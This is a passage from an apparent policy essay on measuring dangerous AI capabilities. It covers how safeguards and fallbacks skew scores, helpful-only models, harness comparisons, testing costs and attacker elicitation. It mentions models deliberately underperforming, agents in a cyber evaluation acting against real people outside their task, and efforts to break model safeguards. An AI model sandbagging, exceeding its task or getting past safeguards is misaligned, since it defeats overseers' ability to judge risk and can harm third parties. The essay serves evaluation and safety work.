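If an assessor knows which tasks the safeguards affected, one way to correct the score is to leave those tasks out. The model solved 42 of the remaining 70, or 60%, which matches its real score here only because the safeguards acted regardless of difficulty. Suppose instead that the model could have solved 27 of the 30 affected tasks and 33 of the other 70. Its real score would still be 60%, but its score on the unaffected tasks would be 47%. Filters target requests that look dangerous, so the tasks they don't affect are unlikely to be a fair sample of the test.

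The safer correction is to count all 30 affected tasks as successes, which METR's guidelines allow for spurious failures. Adding these to the 42 successes on unaffected tasks gives 72. However hard the affected tasks were, the score without the safeguards could not have been higher than that. Adding 30 to the measured score of 48 would instead give 78, because it would count the fallback model's six successes twice.

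If the threshold is 75, the 72 is low enough for the inability claim to hold despite the safeguards, though a better harness might still raise the score. If the threshold is 50, the 72 doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer can't use this test to support its claim and needs to rerun the 30 tasks without safeguards.

This upper bound stops being useful when safeguards affect nearly every run. In a pass-or-fail test where they affected 407 of 410 runs, the bound would be at least 99% for any model. Calculating it also requires a complete record of the affected tasks, which a hidden limit like the one Fable 5 launched with would prevent.

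### The helpful-only reply

Supporters of the product standard can answer the whole objection by separating the harness from the model. The tester keeps the product's harness, turns off the filters and fallback, and replaces the guarded model with a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. The product's safeguards then cannot cause any of the agent's remaining failures.

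Both sides of the comparison must use the same version of the model. In the worked example, an evaluation harness that solved 50 tasks with a helpful-only model would beat the 48 that the product solved with safeguards on, and would appear to meet the standard. But the product would solve 60 with safeguards off, so the harness would fall short by 10. The standard therefore needs an amendment requiring all scores to come from runs with safeguards off.

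Part of this already follows from the word "highest" in the rule. Anthropic ships Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so on cyber tasks the product to match is an agent running Mythos 5, even though few customers can use it. The least restricted product can differ by type of danger, though, because the access programme that Anthropic announced for biologists removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones.

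### What the developer has to supply

Outsiders can't produce a helpful-only version of a closed model, so the developer has to train one and keep it. This version should also match the model being sold. In Anthropic's June tests, the helpful-only version came from an earlier stage of training than the final Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but had not compared them directly. Comparing them on harmless tasks that use the same skills would show whether either version was less capable.

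The developer also has to connect this model to the product's harness, which may contain its own safety instructions. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its chat site, safety instructions in the site's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Similar instructions in a coding agent's prompt could bring back some of the caution that helpful-only training removed, so the developer should take them out for the test.

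Such a model needs secure handling because it will help with almost anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, met a related problem in 2026 when agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its work. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting access was sensible, but it can also lower a score, so assessors should ask about network limits as well as safeguards.

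### Why some reluctance can remain

Helpful-only training does not always remove all the effects of the original refusal training. Anthropic found that its helpful-only Mythos 5 considered refusing, or not trying very hard, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic judged this unlikely to have affected its conclusions much. In the cases it saw, the model still did the work, with no material drop in quality. The model was also generally open about the limits of its work, and several of the most important biology tests used tasks harmless enough that the issue should not arise.

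Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only version's behaviour and found that the model would say an AI should not cooperate with misuse, then cooperate anyway.

This is good evidence that open refusals were rare, but weaker evidence about effort, because a model that deliberately held back might not mention it in its report. An assessor can check whether the model scores lower on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. METR also suggested trying the whole testing procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers fail to discover what that model can do, they could also miss deliberate underperformance in the model they are assessing.

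### What developers report

Practice varies by type of risk, even within one company. For the June 2026 system card, Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for automated tests on novel biological weapons, because refusals did not lower scores there. The cyber results came from Mythos 5 with safeguards off, which is not necessarily the same as helpful-only, because any refusal training would still have been active. In September, Anthropic used a helpful-only model to test whether agents could run influence campaigns.

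These tests account for safeguards much better than they meet the product standard. Anthropic ran every model on ExploitBench with the benchmark's own harness and said it had not used a native one. It did use Claude Code in a public contest to break the safeguards, but the safeguards were on. Neither exercise measured the model's score in Claude Code without safeguards, which the product standard requires.

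Developers disclosed less a year earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions of its models in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI named them as one of the techniques it applied where relevant. The institute listed no helpful-only versions for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some outside evaluators do get unguarded models. Anthropic gives external testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Everyone else has to work with the product, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how three groups scored Fable 5:

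- Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers and published a blended score, which would be 48 in the worked example.
- Vals AI published two scores, one with the fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Those would be 48 and 42. It found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Some runs switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the only sign was a separate log event. They reported results on untouched tasks separately, which corresponds to the 60%.

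All three approaches are reasonable ways to tell customers what they will get. To support a claim that a model can't do something, an outsider should also report the upper bound. If the refusal rate is close to 100%, as it was for Vals AI, the test didn't measure the capability.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute's most recent cyber result shows what testers can learn with safeguards off. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

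The institute had disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment.

Other conditions matter just as much in interpreting the result. The network's design had been through a security review, and the institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own, without human help. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) also reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The result shows that the model can find and follow an unplanned route through a hardened network. It does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company from outside, because the head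 start and the lack of defenders made the task easier.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are closer to the evidence a developer would offer to show that a model is unable to do a task. The institute disabled the safeguards, so filters cannot explain the failures. With the safeguards on, the score alone would not have shown whether the model was weak or the filters had stopped it. To rely on these failures, a developer would still have to show that they were not refusals and that the institute's harness was at least as good as Codex.

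### A safe product can contain a dangerous model

Safeguards are evidence for the claim that a particular deployed product is safe with its likely users, but not for an inability claim, which is about the model.

Mixing the two is circular reasoning. Suppose a developer tests its guarded model, gets the 42 from the worked example, and declares the model below a threshold of 50. Its policy then lets it release the model without the stronger protections. But those protections lowered the score from 60 to 42.

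A developer's argument that the guarded score is the one that matters, because the public will only ever use the guarded product, depends on the safeguards holding. It may be a good argument for releasing the product, but the developer should state that condition. Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic lifts some of them for partners, changed one two days after launch, and adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that a sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

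Testers remove safeguards when measuring capability so that failures reflect the model's limits. To test Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic left them on and chose cyber tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that failures would reflect the safeguards. Its automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the tasks and Fable 5 only 5%. In the public contest, about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced two successes on individual tasks and no general method. The UK institute made some progress against Fable 5's safeguards within days, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible. These results support the release of Fable 5, but they aren't evidence of what Mythos 5 can do.

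When OpenAI prepared its Astra model, it considered the model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. OpenAI said preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level defined by what the model can do. It then scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls to match that level of capability.

### Records to request

An assessor needs enough detail to recalculate the score. For the evaluation harness and for every product in the comparison, the developer should provide:

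- The exact version of the model, whether it is helpful-only, and any comparison between it and the version on sale.
- A dated list of the filters, fallback rules and safety instructions that were active, with written confirmation that no hidden limit was in force.
- Counts of refusals, filter stops and fallbacks for each type of task. Totals for the whole test can conceal a group of tasks that the safeguards blocked completely.
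- For each affected run, the stop reason, the point at which the safeguard acted, and the model that produced each part of the answer. These details may be in the session log and missing from the saved answers.
- The treatment of each affected run: failed, repeated, dropped or counted as a success. METR warns that a score which falls after testers drop or repeat runs is a sign of gaming.
- The score with affected tasks as failures, the score on untouched tasks alone, and the upper bound.
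- Transcripts of the failed runs, with a short explanation of each failure that an outside reviewer can check, including any passage in which the model considers holding back.

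## What it costs to match every product

To apply the product standard, somebody has to test every one of the developer's agents and keep those records for each. The computing bill is five numbers multiplied together:

products × effort settings × tasks × runs per task × price per run

An effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing four products at two effort settings, for example, with five runs of each of 150 tasks, would take 6,000 runs and cost $60,000 at $10 a run. The developer also has to run the same tasks in the evaluation harness, but it would pay for those runs even without the standard.

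Even this leaves out most possibilities, because one product can run in many configurations. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Baltes and Treude (2026) counted 185 settings in Claude Code's documentation in October 2026. If each were an on-off switch, there would be 2^185 combinations. In practice, the standard can cover only a product's default configuration and a few deliberate changes, such as those for unattended work.

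### The price of a run

The $10 figure is an assumption, and real prices from 2026 fall both above and below it. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents turn videos into interactive simulations, an attempt cost about $14 with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 and about $6 with GPT-6 Astra. Software repairs are cheaper. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report costs of $715 to $935, depending on the model, for one pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or about $1.40 to $1.90 a task. Liu and Han paid about $0.40 a run for Opus 5.5 on that benchmark's hardest tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on the Zero Energy network was much more expensive, at about $50.

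| Task and model | Price per run | Cost of 6,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software repairs, Opus 5.5 | $0.40 | $2,400 |
| Mixed software repairs, three models | $1.43 to $1.87 | $8,600 to $11,200 |
| Interactive simulations, GPT-6 Astra | $6 | $36,000 |
| Interactive simulations, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 | $14 | $84,000 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run | $50 | $300,000 |

Long tasks like Zero Energy are too expensive to run 6,000 times, so testers use very few of them, and the UK institute gave each model only 12 attempts. That leaves very little data for comparing harnesses.

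The harness also affects the price. Vats and Golev tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, and OpenCode used about 1.15 million. The ratio was similar with MiniMax M2.5. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so Vats and Golev suspect it sent more text per turn, or that the harnesses count tokens differently.

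A 40-fold difference in tokens can mean a smaller difference in dollars, because agents resend the conversation history at every step and providers charge less for text they have already processed. When Liu and Han applied list prices to each run, the most expensive of their three harnesses cost 8% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. An assessor therefore can't assume that one product will cost the same to run as another.

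### Connecting a product to the tests

Before these runs can start, an engineer has to connect each product to the tests. The product must start without a person at the keyboard, receive the task, use the right version of the model and save its answer where the scoring software can read it.

A bad connection can ruin the comparison. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, by Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), the model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of 350 software faults with a minimal connection and 71.2% with a full one. With the minimal connection, the scoring software could not apply 69.1% of the submitted repairs to the code. A tester who connected a product that badly would record a very low score for it, and a mediocre evaluation harness would then meet the standard.

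Testers can share some of this work. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* is a package that makes Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents available in Inspect, the testing framework METR uses. The agent works inside the test's sandbox, and the package passes its requests to the model through Inspect. METR used the package for its February comparison, but still had plenty of other work to do. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that METR scanned every run for cheating, reviewed the suspicious ones by hand, and ran one family of tasks on a different version of the software because of a scoring fault.

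The connections also need constant upkeep. Meridian Labs (2026) lists 43 versions of the package between September 2025 and May 2026 in its change log. Several repaired what product updates had broken. Claude Code 2.0 dropped a command that the package used, Codex dropped an option, and the download address for Claude Code changed. In October 2025 the package held Codex at an older version for nine days, because newer ones used a type of tool that Inspect did not yet support. Anyone who tested Codex through the default settings during those nine days was testing an old version. Since March 2026, the package has also retried Claude Code's refusals up to three times by default, which matters when counting refusals.

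Labour could easily cost as much as computing. Suppose one engineer needs two weeks to connect and check each product. Four products would take 320 hours, or $48,000 at $150 an hour. METR assumed that rate for skilled work in a study covered by The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

### How many tasks and runs the comparison needs

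Running fewer tasks saves money, but a small test can't detect small differences between products. When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help to show which is better. If the harnesses were equally good, each of those tasks would be a coin toss. The chance that the same harness would solve all m of them is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. A tester who uses the customary 5% limit therefore needs at least six such tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) conclude in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that the smallest gap a test of n tasks can establish is 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points for 48 tasks and 4 points for 150.

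In practice some tasks favour each side, so the gap has to be larger to be detected. Liu and Han calculated how large, based on the rate at which two of their harnesses typically disagreed, which was 14% of tasks. A test of 45 tasks would detect a 12.9-point gap only half the time, and it would miss the usual target of detecting a gap four times in five, however large the gap. A test of 447 tasks would reach that target for a 5.2-point gap. By the same method, the 150 tasks in the illustration would reach it for a gap of about 9 points.

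Those figures assume one run per task. Repeated runs help because much of the disagreement between harnesses is due to chance. If all of it were, five runs of each task would shrink the smallest detectable gap by a factor of the square root of five, from about 9 points to about 4. Varied tasks are still necessary, because if a harness handles web servers well and firewalls badly, running the web-server tasks five times won't reveal its weakness with firewalls.

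Adding products creates a different statistical problem. Suppose the evaluation harness and all eight combinations of product and effort setting in the illustration are equally good. Ignoring ties, each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of the highest score, so on a literal reading of the standard, an adequate harness would fail eight times out of nine.

Running each task more times reduces the shortfall. If results varied as much as they did in Liu and Han's reruns, luck would lift the best of eight single-run scores about 3 points above the true level on 150 tasks. Five runs per task would reduce that to a little over 1 point. The margin of error that the assessor sets in advance should therefore increase with the number of products.

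### Retesting when products change

The bill grows much faster if a new release of a product cancels the old result. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted releases of five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026:

| Harness | Releases per week |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 |
| Codex | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 |
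| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 |

Microsoft's code editor VS Code, used for comparison, had 0.8 releases a week. At Codex's rate, there would be about 161 releases in 13 weeks. A full retest of one product takes 1,500 runs (150 tasks, five runs each, at two effort settings), which costs $15,000 at $10 a run. Retesting at every release would therefore cost about $2.4 million, or roughly $1.5 million or $3.4 million at the two prices in *Video2World*.

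These totals are probably too high, because the counts seem to include test versions that few customers install. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 288 releases of Qwen Code, but their description of its history implies only about 43 stable ones, or 1.5 a week. If the same share of Codex releases are stable, Codex has about 24 stable releases in 13 weeks, and retesting at each one would cost about $360,000 in total.

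Whether retesting is worth even that much depends on how far an update can change the score. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested this by running 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which they hosted on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 software repairs twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt. The 3,500 runs took several weeks.

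The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average. Individual releases ranged from 23% to about 39%, with no significant trend. Average token use per task, however, rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. The opening prompt had grown by about 8%, and newer releases took 18% more turns. Since the harness resends the whole conversation at each turn, the two increases compounded.

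This is good evidence against paying for a full retest at every release, as is Liu and Han's finding that a year-old version of Claude Code scored within one task of a newer one. But both results come from software repair with a fixed model, a test of 50 tasks could miss a modest improvement, and the model in the Qwen study was fairly weak. On CORE-Bench, the large gap between Claude Code and the evaluators' harness appeared with a new model, so a new model is a much better reason to repeat the comparison than a new release of the product.

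Because token use has risen, a token limit that was generous for last year's release may now cut runs short and make the product seem to have got worse. In the Qwen study, failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones. Tests used to support a claim of inability consist largely of failures, so they may cost much more per run than a benchmark's average.

### Cheaper options

A developer can run every product on a small development set (practice tasks separate from the final test) and put only the best through the full test, much as METR does when it chooses a harness for each model. With 30 practice tasks, the eight combinations in the illustration need 1,200 runs. The winner then needs 750 more, so the total cost falls from $60,000 to $19,500. But the winner on the practice tasks may not be the best on the final test. OpenCode's large lead with one model on Liu and Han's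 hard tasks, for example, nearly vanished on their larger and easier set. A developer that practises on easy tasks could discard the product that would have scored highest on the dangerous ones.

Successive halving saves more by dropping weak candidates early. The tester gives every candidate a small equal budget, removes the worse half, splits more money among the rest and repeats. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method on old results for 34 agent set-ups and 48 tasks, which cost about $5,400 to test in full. With $354 of testing, the method chose an agent statistically tied with the best one 80% of the time.

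A statistical tie is too lenient a standard for this purpose, however. On those 48 tasks, an agent that trailed the leader by 14.6 points still counted as tied, and a gap that size could put a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold. With a quarter of the full budget, halving found the best agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices scored just 1.4 points below the best on average. Halving is a reasonable way to decide which products to test fully, but it is a poor substitute for the full test.

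Testers can also shorten the runs. Shi and colleagues trained a program on more than 21,000 past runs to predict success or failure while an agent is still working, and stopped each run once the prediction was confident enough. This removed 13% to 26% of the steps and changed solve rates by one or two points on average. New dangerous-capability tests have few past runs to train such a program on, and stopping early might record a failure for an agent that would have recovered later. The reduction in steps is too small to justify that risk when the developer wants to show that a model can't do something.

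Freezing a version of each product makes results repeatable. Baltes and Treude want researchers to share a fixed "reference harness" for this reason. Their survey found that of 325 published experiments with coding agents, only 15 came with the exact version of every harness. A frozen version solves that problem, but it slowly stops representing what customers and staff use, as happened with the CORE-Bench team's own harness. A freeze should end when the developer releases a new model.

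The developer could instead retest only after certain named changes, such as new tools, different limits or a new way of shortening long conversations. Ben Sghaier and colleagues offer some support for such a list. Changes to how Qwen Code managed the conversation tended to go with higher token use, and large changes to how it communicated with the model tended to go with lower scores. Changes to its security features appeared harmless. These were modest correlations across 35 releases, so they are only hints about which changes might matter.

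The weakness of this arrangement is that important changes can sound minor in their descriptions. In one Qwen Code release, the solve rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the researchers traced the drop to an update described as removing a redundant check and adding tests. That explanation is uncertain, because a drop of this size could easily occur by chance somewhere among 34 updates. A developer can still check for such changes by running a fixed set of 20 tasks once on each stable release, which costs $200 per release in the illustration. By the 6/n rule, this check can only establish a gap of 30 points or more, so it will catch a broken product but will miss one that is only moderately better.

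Accepting one strong, well-documented harness and skipping the products takes the least work. This suits outsiders who can't access a developer's internal agents. But no harness performed best with all seven models in Liu and Han's tests, so testers have to check that a harness that was strong with one model is also strong with the next. Without some comparison against a product, the assessor has to take the tester's word for it.

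### Choosing which products to test

A combination of these methods keeps most of the standard's value at a much lower price. The developer and assessor could agree on the following steps:

1. Before seeing any scores, list every shipped and internal agent that runs the model. Treat agents that share the same harness and tools as one.
2. Remove an agent only if it can't attempt the dangerous task after reasonable preparation. Keep any agent that has specially relevant tools or that the developer's own researchers use for similar work.
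3. Try the remaining agents on practice tasks as hard as the real ones, at the highest effort setting. Check a lower setting on at least one agent, in case long reasoning uses up the budget.
4. Give the best two agents the full test. Add a third if it has different tools and the practice results can't separate it from them.
5. Repeat the process for each new model and after the named changes, with the small fixed test in between.

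In the illustration, practice runs for four products on 30 tasks, twice each, cost $2,400. The full test of two products at one effort setting costs $15,000. The total is $17,400, less than a third of the original bill, not counting the check of a lower effort setting.

The closer the best score is to the capability threshold, the more additional testing the assessor should require. If the threshold is 50% and every product scores around 10%, a missed gap of 5 points would not affect the conclusion. If the best score is 46%, the same gap could determine whether the developer's claim is true, so the assessor should insist on more tasks and a full test of every plausible product.

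### Who should pay

For a company that develops frontier models, $60,000 is a small expense, less than the yearly cost of one engineer. The company also pays only the cost of running its own model, which is presumably below the list price. Its main constraint is skilled staff, since an engineer who spends eight weeks connecting products could have spent that time writing better tasks. The objection is strongest against testing every product at every release, and fairly weak against testing two products for each new model.

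Outside evaluators face much tighter limits. *Player-1* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, estimated that a full evaluation of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $110,000 at list prices, and concentrated on other models because of the expense. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 through subscriptions at about $220 a month each, and suggested that the same work might have cost ten times as much at API prices. Subscriptions save money, but they give access to the ordinary product with its safeguards on, so they can't supply the safeguards-off scores that the standard needs.

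A well-funded evaluator can spend heavily on a single question, but doing so for every developer and every new model would be much harder to sustain. The Decoder reports that METR allowed each of six models up to $10,000 in computing to speed up the training of a small language model, which puts the cost of that one comparison at up to $60,000.

The developer should therefore pay for the comparison. It is making the claim and stands to gain from a release with lighter protections, and only it can provide the internal agents and the helpful-only model. The cost also roughly scales with the size of the company. In the illustration, a developer with one product would pay $15,000 and a developer with four would pay $60,000. Each developer could also maintain the connection between its product and the common testing frameworks, because its engineers know in advance when an update will break something.

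Paying for the tests gives the developer a chance to leave out an awkward product or to stop improving the evaluation harness as soon as it passes. The assessor should approve the list of products before testing begins and choose a sample of runs for an outsider to repeat, charged to the developer's account. Running fifty tasks twice in one product would cost about $1,000 at $10 a run. These runs would be too few to settle a close comparison, but enough to show whether the developer had connected the product badly.

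## How far a determined attacker could exceed the standard

A company usually stops improving a coding agent when further work would no longer earn back its cost. An attacker needs the agent to do one particular thing, and may keep working on it for months after a product team would have moved on. To support an inability claim, a developer therefore needs an upper limit on what such an attacker could get out of the model. A product's score shows only how the model performs in the product the developer found worth building. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to match relevant misuse actors' ability to elicit capabilities, which the product standard does not require.

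### What an attacker could add

Attackers can build a harness for a single task, much as the group that misused Claude Code put its own framework around the product. They can also make more attempts, spend more on computing, have experts guide the agent and, where the weights are available, train the model further.

The effect of extra attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

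1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. A tester who reported only the 5% would describe the average attempt accurately but greatly understate the chance that a patient attacker eventually succeeds.

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can start again from the same point and can tell when an attempt has worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that hacking often meets both conditions. An attacker studying a program on their own computer can reset it after each failure, and success is usually obvious. The success rate on the first attempt matters more on a live network, which may lock accounts or block the intruder after a few failures.

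Wei and colleagues also measured how much an attacker could gain on a small budget. They started with an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 58% of 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. With less than $36 of computing and no help from people or stronger models, they improved that result by more than 40%, to above 80%. Part of the gain comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The tasks were also easy and the model was weak by current standards, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much a frontier model would gain. However, almost any attacker could afford to spend this much.

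Extra compute seems to help more with hacking than with ordinary coding. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested models with ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a security flaw to find a hidden code, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. Most comparisons between products and other harnesses use software repairs, so these comparisons are a poor guide to what an attacker could gain by using more compute.

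Expert guidance is harder to measure because its effect depends on the expert. Several Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 thought it had enough raw ability for an entry-level researcher's work. With some guidance, it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day. Those were research tasks, but a skilled attacker could guide a model in the same way, and a test without human guidance would not measure the benefit.

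### Testers as stand-ins for the attacker

A developer can estimate how far an attacker could exceed the standard by having its own testers play the attacker. Some safety researchers describe this as replacing the attacker with a stand-in who is at least as dangerous. They distinguish it from elicitation meant to expose a model that is holding back, which requires different evidence. For a human attacker, the assessor has to compare the testers' labour and skill with the attacker's.

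Suppose the threat is a terrorist working alone, and the developer hires a hundred full-time contractors to try to draw out the dangerous capability. The contractors outnumber the likely attackers of that kind, and each is probably more skilled. If they fail, the developer has good reason to think a lone terrorist would fail too.

A product team, however large, does much worse in this comparison because hardly any of its labour goes into the dangerous task. A separate team that works on that task only briefly may also fall behind. Five specialists working for six weeks provide 30 person-weeks, while three attackers working for a year provide about 150. The specialists may make up the difference with better skills, more computing and inside knowledge of the model, but the developer should have to explain why it expects them to.

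The comparison also goes out of date, because people around the world keep publishing better harnesses and training methods. This matters little on the day of the test, because testers can read the same papers as attackers. A year later, attackers will have methods that the testers never tried. If the model has stayed on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test and tighten its safeguards, but it can't take back weights that are already public.

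OpenAI tried to allow for capable attackers before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

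The result was reassuring for its time. The retrained model scored below o3 across OpenAI's own tests, and o3 was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained model performed about as well as o3. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High".

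In the same work, the released model's score was a poor measure of what an attacker could get from it. The model scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human experts. The gain came partly from removing the refusals and partly from better biology skills, and an attacker would benefit from both.

This is much stronger evidence about what an attacker could achieve than a comparison with Codex would have been, because OpenAI's staff worked on the dangerous tasks themselves. But it covers only the methods of August 2025, and anyone who has kept the weights can try newer methods.

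### How large the gaps have been

The ideal study would compare a model's performance on a set of dangerous tasks in the developer's best product with its performance on the same tasks after a skilled team had worked for months to elicit its capabilities. No public study does exactly this, so an assessor has to use results from studies that partly resemble it.

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness and solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public harness known to use the same model had reached 62.2%. They forecast a much smaller gap for January 2026 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at 55% against 66%. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into Cybench. A small gap may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard to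 improve on the simple harness.

A more recent comparison found a gap of almost the same size as the one on SWE-bench. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The three harnesses were ReAct, the simple loop that METR also uses, one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that made the model write a full plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points.

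That figure probably overstates what the harness alone contributed. It excludes runs affected by a software fault in handling replies from Anthropic's service, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two harnesses shared a set of tools and both clearly beat ReAct, so the tools could explain much of the difference. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning off to control costs, and a model that can reason at length might need less help with planning.

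*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of one coding harness, with the same tools, on 169 software repairs. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, with the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) limited to 20,480 tokens. The ordinary configuration, which kept the whole history in view and stopped when the window was full, solved 43 tasks. The other, which shortened old tool output and prompted the model to change course when it was stuck, solved 72.

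With a context window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations solved 102 and 101 tasks. The better configuration had been compensating for a lack of context space, and enlarging the window helped more than managing the space well. A tester should therefore look for limits like this one before refining the harness design. But an attacker who runs an open model on cheap hardware may be stuck with a small window and would benefit from the better configuration. Lewis tested only small open-weight models, with one run per task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models.

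In hacking, indirect evidence suggests a gap. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about as good as o3 at capture-the-flag tasks and could not complete any of its simulated network attacks unaided. The security company XBOW then put GPT-5 into its specialised harness. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose to 79%, from 55% with the mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models XBOW had used before.

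XBOW changed the model and kept the harness, so those 24 points are not an elicitation gap. XBOW also sells the harness, and it did not report GPT-5's score on the same tasks in a general one. Still, the result shows that a specialised harness can reveal progress that general tests miss. OpenAI had found little difference between GPT-5 and o3 in its tests, while XBOW found GPT-5 far better than any model it had used.

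Anthropic found a gap between its standard harness and an experimental one when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level machine-learning code. Its best result was 190 times faster than the original with the standard harness and 427 times faster with the experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold improvement takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold improvement about 40, so the change of harness raised the result from roughly one day of expert work to more than a week. Both figures are best results, so a larger number of attempts could account for some of the difference.

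Anthropic acknowledged that for its threshold on automating AI research, "the margin to the threshold is unclear." The case also shows that the product standard could let a developer leave an experimental harness out of the comparison, because such a harness may be neither a shipped product nor a tool that staff use in their work. The standard should cover every harness in which the developer has seen a higher score on the relevant tasks, since the model has demonstrably reached that level.

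### Whether newer models narrow the gap

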